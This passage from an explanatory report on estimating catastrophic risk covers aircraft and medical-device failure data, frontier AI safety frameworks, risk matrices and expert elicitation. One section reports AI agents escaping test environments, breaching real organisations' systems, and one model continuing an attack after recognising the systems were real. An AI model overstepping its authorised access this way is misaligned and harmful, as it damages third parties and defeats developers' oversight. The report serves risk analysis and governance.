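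Grading an MCAS failure as Major implied that pilots would very rarely lose control after one, even though severity grades are supposed to avoid the need for a probability. If MCAS failed as often as the Major grade allows, once in 100,000 hours, pilots could lose control in no more than 1 failure in 10,000 for crashes to stay within the catastrophic limit of one in a billion hours. If they lost control in 1 failure in 100, crashes would be 100 times as frequent as the limit allows. Nobody had evidence that pilots were that reliable, least of all pilots who did not know that MCAS existed.

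The KNKT told victims' families that Boeing's assumption was "consistent with current industry guidelines" but had turned out to be wrong, according to The Jakarta Post (2019). The NTSB, the American accident investigation agency, also traced the assumption to FAA guidance and recommended changing how manufacturers make such assumptions. Another company that followed the same guidance might well have reached the same grade.

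A severity grade is easier to refute than a probability because one crash is enough to show that a failure can be catastrophic, however many hours the aircraft has flown. But that correction comes too late for the people on board, and an aircraft that has not crashed may still have wrongly graded failures.

### What medical recalls can measure

The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them, or 7.7%, to software. In 192 of those 242, manufacturers had introduced the fault by changing the software after its initial release.

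The 79% share does not mean that updates are riskier than original releases, because the risk per update also depends on how many updates manufacturers issued. If they issued ten for every original release, each update was less than half as likely as an original release to cause a recall.

In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn studied 383 software recalls from 1983 to 1997 and could identify the type of fault in 342. Logic errors accounted for 43% of these, including cases where the designers had not planned for two conditions occurring together. Calculation errors accounted for another 24%.

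Only 109 of the reports had enough detail to show what would have triggered the failure. All but three of those failures required only one or two conditions. For example, one pump's display stopped updating properly when a nurse gave an extra dose while the pump was calculating doses by body weight. The most complicated failure required four conditions, one of which was that 31 days had passed.

This is useful for testing. A device with 20 inputs and 10 settings each has 10^20 possible combinations, but Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that covers every pair of settings in 180 tests. Such tests might have found the Ivenix pump fault, which froze the screen only when an entry combined two leading zeros with a rate above the drug library's limits. Still, the 109 cases may be simpler than the rest. Many of the other reports gave the cause only as "software error", perhaps because the manufacturer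 never found out exactly what had happened.

Recall data do not give a failure rate, because a recall is a decision about a product and can follow either a single fault found before anyone used the device or hundreds of failures in hospitals. None of the recalls Wallace and Kuhn studied involved deaths or serious injuries, but the two researchers did not have enough information to estimate what would have happened if the devices had stayed in use.

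Accidents may also go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study from the 1980s which found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. At the time of the first Therac-25 accidents, manufacturers had to report such events but hospitals did not. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

Suppose a pump manufacturer has four reports of the same failure. If hospitals report every case, there have been four failures, but if they report only 1%, there have been about 400. Suppose also that nobody knows whether hospitals have used the pump for 5 million or 50 million infusions. The failure rate could then be anywhere from 1 in 12.5 million infusions to 1 in 12,500, a 1,000-fold range.

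Trends in medical device recalls are also hard to interpret. Wallace and Kuhn attribute 6% of recalls from 1983 to 1991 to software. The National Academies put the share at 11.3% for 1999 to 2005, and FDAnews reports 24% for 2011. But by 2006 more than half of the medical devices on the American market involved software, so the share could have risen even if each program had become more reliable. In the first quarter of 2026, software caused 24 of 219 recall events, or 11%, according to an industry index reported by the trade magazine 24x7. Part of the difference from 2011 may come from how each source classifies causes.

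Researchers have also counted recalls of medical devices that use AI. TechTarget reports that 60 of 950 such devices, or about 6%, were associated with a total of 182 recalls. But to know how often one of these devices will give a wrong result, a hospital still needs the number of uses and the number of errors.

### AI agents that got out of their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models also got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

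The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, Claude gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests should have had no internet connection, and Claude was told in its instructions there was none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left one open.

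These figures are unusual because they include the number of trials. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. But four of the six used the same scenario and affected the same organisation, so it is safer to count three separate incidents, or 1 in 47,000. Even if those three are independent, they are so few that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

The earliest incident was in April, but nobody at Anthropic noticed any of them until the review in July. Before then, someone counting the known incidents would have found none, and the 3/n rule would have put the rate below 1 in 47,000 per run. That is half the rate at which the review found runs that reached real systems. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the rule requires someone to have noticed every failure, which is one of the conditions Ladkin and Littlewood set for using operating history.

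It is also unclear how far the figure applies to future tests. If the open connection was the main cause, closing it should make such incidents much rarer. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). That is plausible for a model that mistook real computers for part of an exercise. But one of the three models, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognising that the systems were real. The newest of the three stopped once it recognised this, though Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

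A separate incident suggests that the connection was not the only problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the institute also found unauthorised actions by OpenAI's agents. The models in Anthropic's tests and in the institute's test of Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards that Anthropic uses for public releases, so such behaviour could be much rarer in ordinary use.

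Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and notified the outside testing company and the affected organisations it could reach. At the end of August it announced that testing would resume, with closer monitoring, stronger containment and new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. By then OpenAI had published a review of its own incident, carried out by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic was planning a similar review.

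The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as the first test of how the EU will enforce its AI rules. Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the companies could be fined up to 3% of their annual sales. In early December the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing. If it does not, companies may have less reason to investigate near misses in the laboratory and report them to regulators.

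### What an incident database contains

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents. The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels an event an "incident" if AI contributed to actual harm and a "hazard" if it plausibly could have. (ISO 14971 uses "hazard" differently.) A typical entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a short summary written by AI, an explanation of the label and a warning that the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

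Such entries help researchers find examples and see what kinds of failure recur, but they are a poor basis for estimating rates. This entry counts the breaches of three organisations as one event, while another database might count three. Its summary also omits the number of test runs, which is needed to calculate a rate and which Anthropic's own account gives as 141,006. A rise in the number of entries could mean that AI systems are failing more often, that more people are using them or that journalists are paying more attention.

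### Near misses and events that have not happened

If companies had used frontier models for four years without a catastrophe, the 3/n rule would give a 95% upper limit of 0.75 catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing. Near misses are more common, so developers can estimate how often they occur and notice when the rate changes.

Incidents can also test assumptions about what happens after the first failure. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so it would be unwise to assume that victims will raise the alarm. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew experienced the same MCAS failure and took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and stop it. That one flight was strong evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond within a few seconds, but nobody acted on it in time.

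People often overlook near misses, especially when most malfunctions are harmless. One radiation therapist reported that a Therac-25 had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them. Developers who test thousands of AI agents could have a similar problem. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

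To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from near misses, an analyst also needs to know what fraction of near misses would lead to one. Suppose agents escape their test environments ten times a year. There would be a catastrophe every ten years on average if 1 escape in 100 led to one, but only every 10,000 years if 1 in 100,000 did. After ten escapes without a catastrophe, the analyst could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 4 escapes lead to one. Even that limit assumes that future escapes will resemble past ones, and a more capable model could do more damage after escaping.

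Escapes from test environments are also evidence about only some catastrophes. They are very little help in estimating how often someone will try to use a model to build a biological weapon, for example. The near misses for that risk would be failed or interrupted attempts, and developers can count only the ones they detect.

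## How frontier AI developers and regulators decide without a probability

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to decide whether it could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or on its own. Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse it or how many would succeed, so most developers ask the narrower question of whether the model has the abilities a catastrophe would require. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI.

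### From a severe harm to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. To set one, the developer starts with a severe harm, such as a biological attack, and asks what prevents people from causing it today. For known weapons, one obstacle is a lack of skill. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, the obstacle is that there may be only hundreds of world-class specialists. A second threshold covers models that can replace such a specialist.

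The developer then needs a test. Developers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or trials in which novices write a plan with the model's help. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, as a shared feature of these policies, the intention to bring out a model's full abilities, since a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower limit on the model's abilities, because users may later find better prompts and tools.

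Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards. At the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, restrictions on who can bypass those filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

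The probability of an attack depends on whether the model has the ability, how many people try to exploit it, how often they get past the safeguards, and how often they then succeed with the practical work. The threshold covers only the model's ability and reduces it to a yes or no. If 100 vetted laboratories can use one model and a billion people can use another, the second is far more likely to contribute to an attack, but both cross the threshold if they can help a novice. Developers consider such differences later, when they judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

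Some thresholds contain numbers, but these measure ability rather than the probability of a catastrophe once the threshold is met. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is the probable cause. If better hardware and methods normally amount to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold increase in a year.

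### When tests cannot rule out an ability

The substitute tests are better at showing that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. A model that cannot answer basic laboratory questions is unlikely to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but one that answers them all may still be unable to do so. As models improved, they passed more of these tests, and developers could no longer be sure that the models were below the thresholds.

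In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but could not clearly rule that out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, novices planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 63% with the model's help and 25% without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, committed the company to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" but gave no figure for an acceptable level.

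OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The company's governance framework now describes this as a way to add a safety margin. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that by December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

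The precaution is similar to the convention in medical software, where a pump manufacturer assumes that the software will fail. An AI developer instead assumes that the model has a dangerous ability. Neither assumes that anyone will be harmed. If a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability, treating it as certain multiplies the estimated risk by just over three. The estimate will still be far too low if the developer underestimates the number of attackers by a factor of 100.

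In 2026 OpenAI replaced one such assumption with evidence. In August it paused work on a model called Astra because it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

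Developers take a precaution of this kind only if they suspect that the model might have the ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for every model at least as capable as one called Sol, which takes about 20% more computing. A rule based on general capability is less likely to miss a dangerous model than one triggered by a worrying result on a particular test, but it also uses the extra computing on models that turn out to be harmless.

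Anthropic found automated research similarly hard to assess. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). To supplement this verdict, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

### The frameworks in late 2026

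Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. The company has kept its ASL-3 protections but no longer assigns a numbered safety level to each threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. At the threshold for known weapons, for example, they should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a claim about probability, but Anthropic does not say how large an increase counts as significant.

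Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and makes narrower promises about its own conduct. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow. But the change leaves outsiders with fewer firm promises to hold Anthropic to.

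The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards. On its website, Anthropic describes these reports as quantifying risk. But even if a report includes a probability, the policy has no numerical limit to compare it with.

OpenAI has two frameworks. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, while the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. In the newer document, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published risk tiers describe only what a model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited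 the systems the company was building.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines some of its thresholds, called "critical capability levels", by how much a model would add to expected harm. Expected harm is normally calculated from probabilities, but the framework gives neither a probability nor a maximum.

| Framework | What triggers stronger safeguards | Numerical limit on probability |
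|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Abilities, or how people use the model | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk tiers based on capability | None, though OpenAI estimates probabilities |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Critical capability levels, some based on expected harm | None |

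### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The first argument can be enough for a weak model, but once tests can no longer rule the ability out, the developer needs evidence about the safeguards or the model's behaviour.

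In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release.

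A safety case lets a developer combine evidence that would be hard to express as one number. For example, the developer could cite failed attempts to bypass a filter, records of how quickly staff respond to alerts, and tests of whether the model behaves differently when there is no sign that it is being monitored. A reviewer can challenge each part separately but still has to decide whether the whole argument is strong enough. Without a limit on risk, two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

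Anthropic acknowledges this problem and suggests that independent bodies should eventually judge such arguments. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outside review is required only if the trust that oversees the company requests it, or if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. These arrangements make someone responsible for the decision, as the American military standard does, but that person usually works for the company that wants to release the model.

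### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires measures against systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models) to account for their severity and probability. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk.

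These estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A developer could report a 1–5% chance of damage between €1 billion and €10 billion, or write "probability: unlikely, impact: high". The code therefore requires an estimate of probability, but the estimate can be verbal. Developers must also define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add risk estimates to those definitions.

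The code requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for tests that underestimate a model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. The code does not specify how large the margin should be, and there is no obvious unit for measuring it. Anthropic's first policy set a numerical margin, which required tests to give enough warning for a sixfold increase in effective computing power. In October 2024 the company reported that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods, so for one type of risk it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

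California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
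- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives numbers for severity but only the words "foreseeable and material" for probability. A developer who estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic could not tell from the definition whether the risk counts. The FDA's use of "probable" leaves medical device manufacturers with a similar problem.

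SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The possible fine gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague.

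### What a risk matrix loses

Rating a risk's likelihood as "unlikely" and its severity as "high" places it in a cell of a risk matrix, the kind of grid that device manufacturers use. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

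Suppose a risk matrix defines "unlikely" as less than a 1% chance per year, "possible" as 1–10%, and "high" severity as 100 to 10,000 deaths. A cyberattack with a 2% chance of killing 200 people would be rated possible and high, while a biological attack with a 0.8% chance of killing 9,000 people would be rated unlikely and high. The matrix would rank the cyberattack as the greater risk, even though it would cause an average of 4 deaths a year, compared with 72 for the biological attack.

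A single cell can also contain very different risks. In this example, the average number of deaths in the cell for "possible" and "high" ranges from 1 to 1,000 a year. If the top severity grade begins at 50 deaths, as in SB 53, an explosion that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills 6 million would get the same grade.

Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when the more probable hazards tend to be less severe. For example, a matrix might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and rate a hazard as low if both are below 0.5 and as medium if only one is above. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is then medium, while one with 0.375 for both is low. Yet probability times severity is 0.065 for the first and about 0.14 for the second, so the hazard rated low is about twice as large. The more probable harms from AI probably also tend to be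 less severe, at least to some extent, since small frauds are common and catastrophes are rare.

These comparisons treat risk as probability multiplied by severity, which ISO 14971 does not require. A company especially concerned with avoiding the worst outcomes could reasonably rank risks differently. But it would need to choose that ranking deliberately, whereas a matrix can reverse the order because of where someone drew the lines between its grades.

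### The case for and against risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. British nuclear regulators, for example, consider a plant unacceptable if its yearly chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers should adopt similar limits.

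Their main argument for such limits is that they are more principled, because they concern the harm people want to avoid. A capability threshold does not show whether its safeguards leave a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. With limits on risk, a company could check whether it was spending too much on cybersecurity and too little on biology. A company that already wanted to release a model would also find it harder to decide that the risk was acceptable after seeing the estimate. Because a risk threshold does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers could switch to better ones as they became available.

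The main argument against a strict limit on risk is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A limit would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, and the unjustified figures in the Therac-25 fault tree show how easily this can happen even without one. Koessler and colleagues add that general-purpose AI has many beneficial uses as well as harmful ones, so setting a limit means deciding how much risk the benefits justify. Having to make that decision is not a good reason to prefer capability thresholds, because a developer who chooses a capability threshold makes the same decision implicitly.

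Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The probability of an attack is then about 0.2% a year. If a regulator allows AI to add no more than 0.1 percentage points, each group's chance can rise to 1.5 in 10,000. The developer would set the capability threshold at the point where a model raises a group's chance of success by half. If safeguards kept 18 of the 20 groups from getting the model's help, the other two could each have a chance of up to 6 in 10,000 without the total exceeding the limit.

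This makes the reasoning behind a capability threshold visible, but the threshold's reliability depends on the estimates. If there were 200 groups instead of 20, the threshold would allow a model without safeguards to improve each group's chance by only 5%. Koessler and colleagues therefore think that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve. They encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now, but think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set them because the public bears much of the risk.

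A limit must also specify whether it applies to one model or to the whole industry. If attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's model, releasing another may add very little risk. If five developers reason this way, however, each may find the risk it adds acceptable while the total risk stays high. Anthropic allows comparisons with competitors in its decisions, but if a comparison plays a major role, its board and its oversight trust must approve the Risk Report.

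### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

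All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified. A company that copied the best commitments would still have scored only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

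The scores depend heavily on the choice of standard. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management proposal that some of them had helped write. That proposal requires an explicit limit on the probability and severity of harm, so a company that rejects numerical limits because it considers the estimates unreliable will still lose marks. Stelling and colleagues also scored the companies' written policies, not how well the companies followed them. They did the scoring before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in 2026.

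## Asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe

To limit the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe, a regulator would need an estimate of it. There are no past catastrophes to count, so most published estimates come from asking people what they think. AI researchers call a person's guess their "p(doom)", and there is no scientific way to determine the true odds, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Published answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because people disagree and partly because researchers ask them different questions.

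### How structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probability judgements from specialists. Analysts also use it to supply individual numbers for quantitative risk models. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes one such procedure, whose name is short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the questions and privately write down their first answers. A facilitator shows everyone the results, and the group discusses the evidence and clears up differences in how people understood the questions. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and an analyst combines these estimates mathematically.

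For each unknown quantity, an expert answers four questions, which Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, word roughly as follows:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

An expert asked how many serious incidents AI developers will report next year might give a low estimate of 5, a high estimate of 60 and a best guess of 20, with 80% confidence that the true number will fall within that range. This format tends to reduce overconfidence, and it lets researchers check the answers later. If an expert is always 80% confident, the ranges should contain the true value for about 8 questions out of 10. Hemming and colleagues call such an expert well calibrated. Calibration alone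 is not enough, because an expert could achieve it by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 76 people, who answered 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as what monitoring teams would find when they counted starfish or measured coral bleaching. A group's pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. Choosing the most eminent people may not help much. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly.

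The Delphi method is similar but keeps participants anonymous. Over several rounds, they give ratings and reasons, read a summary of the others' responses, and can then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Neither method creates new evidence. If everyone on a panel shares the same mistaken assumption, discussion may make them more confident in it.

### Giving more weight to accurate experts

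The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model, which weights experts by their accuracy. Experts answer calibration questions along with the questions of interest. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes calibration questions as closely related questions whose true answers the researchers know or will learn during the study.

For each question, an expert typically gives three values that they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 calibration questions, about two true answers should fall outside the range between the expert's lowest and highest values. If ten do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing at least that many. The Classical Model uses a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score. It multiplies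 this by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Informativeness scores vary much less than accuracy scores, so narrow ranges do little to raise the combined score of an expert whose ranges usually miss the truth.

Hemming and colleagues cite a review of 73 studies which showed that such weights can improve a group's judgement. Suitable calibration questions are hard to find for AI catastrophes. Researchers can ask about next year's benchmark scores or cybercrime losses, but a person who predicts those well might still be badly wrong about a catastrophe.

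### Combining 1% and 50%

Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. There are several reasonable ways to combine them:

- The arithmetic mean is (0.01 + 0.5)/2, or 25.5%.
- The geometric mean is the square root of 0.01 × 0.5, or about 7.1%.
- The geometric mean of the odds is about 9.1%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the square root of 1/99 × 1 is about 0.10, which corresponds to that probability.

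The plain geometric mean can produce probabilities for catastrophe and no catastrophe that don't add up to 100%. Applied to the probabilities of no catastrophe, 99% and 50%, it gives 70.4%. Adding the 7.1% for catastrophe makes only 77.5%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead avoids this problem.

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the higher estimate. If the first expert changed their answer from 1% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 25.5% to 25.0%, but the geometric mean would fall from 7.1% to 0.07%. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two experts is right and we have no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are trying to measure the same thing and tend to be wrong by some factor, such as ten times too high or too low. In an online discussion of *Dissolving AI risk*, an analysis that used geometric means, participants saw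 a case for using geometric means of odds by default, but also a reasonable argument for simple averages.

Larger studies often report the median, the middle answer. If five experts say 1% and four say 50%, the median is 1% and the arithmetic mean is 22.8%. If one of the five switches to 50%, the median jumps to 50%, while the mean rises only to 28.2%. The median is a good summary when most experts roughly agree, but it can be misleading when they split into two groups with very different answers.

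### The 2022 tournament

Opinion on AI risk fell into two camps in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports that 89 experts and 80 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of forecasting, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, compared with 2.13% for the median superforecaster.

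Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked soon enough to reward the forecasters, so FRI rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts. Participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. However, superforecasters did well mainly because they could predict other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so the result may not mean that the lower estimates are better.

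Months of argument changed few minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. With a gap that large, the pooled result depends mainly on how many people from each group the researchers invite.

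### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to weapons. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

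On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if companies and governments continued as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. In a scenario with practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

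This study counted an outcome as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or severe damage to society. The full scale, in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, also lists global democratic collapse and a total surveillance state. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) made this definition sound narrower by reporting a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". An expert who expected a $150 billion cyberattack that killed nobody would also have contributed to that figure.

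The experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of the risks would become catastrophic. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, that chance would be 85%. But many of these risks have common causes, and some of the categories overlap, so the true figure could be much lower. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions like the 85% figure from their results.

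### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI every month for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In May and June 2026, FRI asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, using the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament (more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years). The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

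The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' answers for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
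| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
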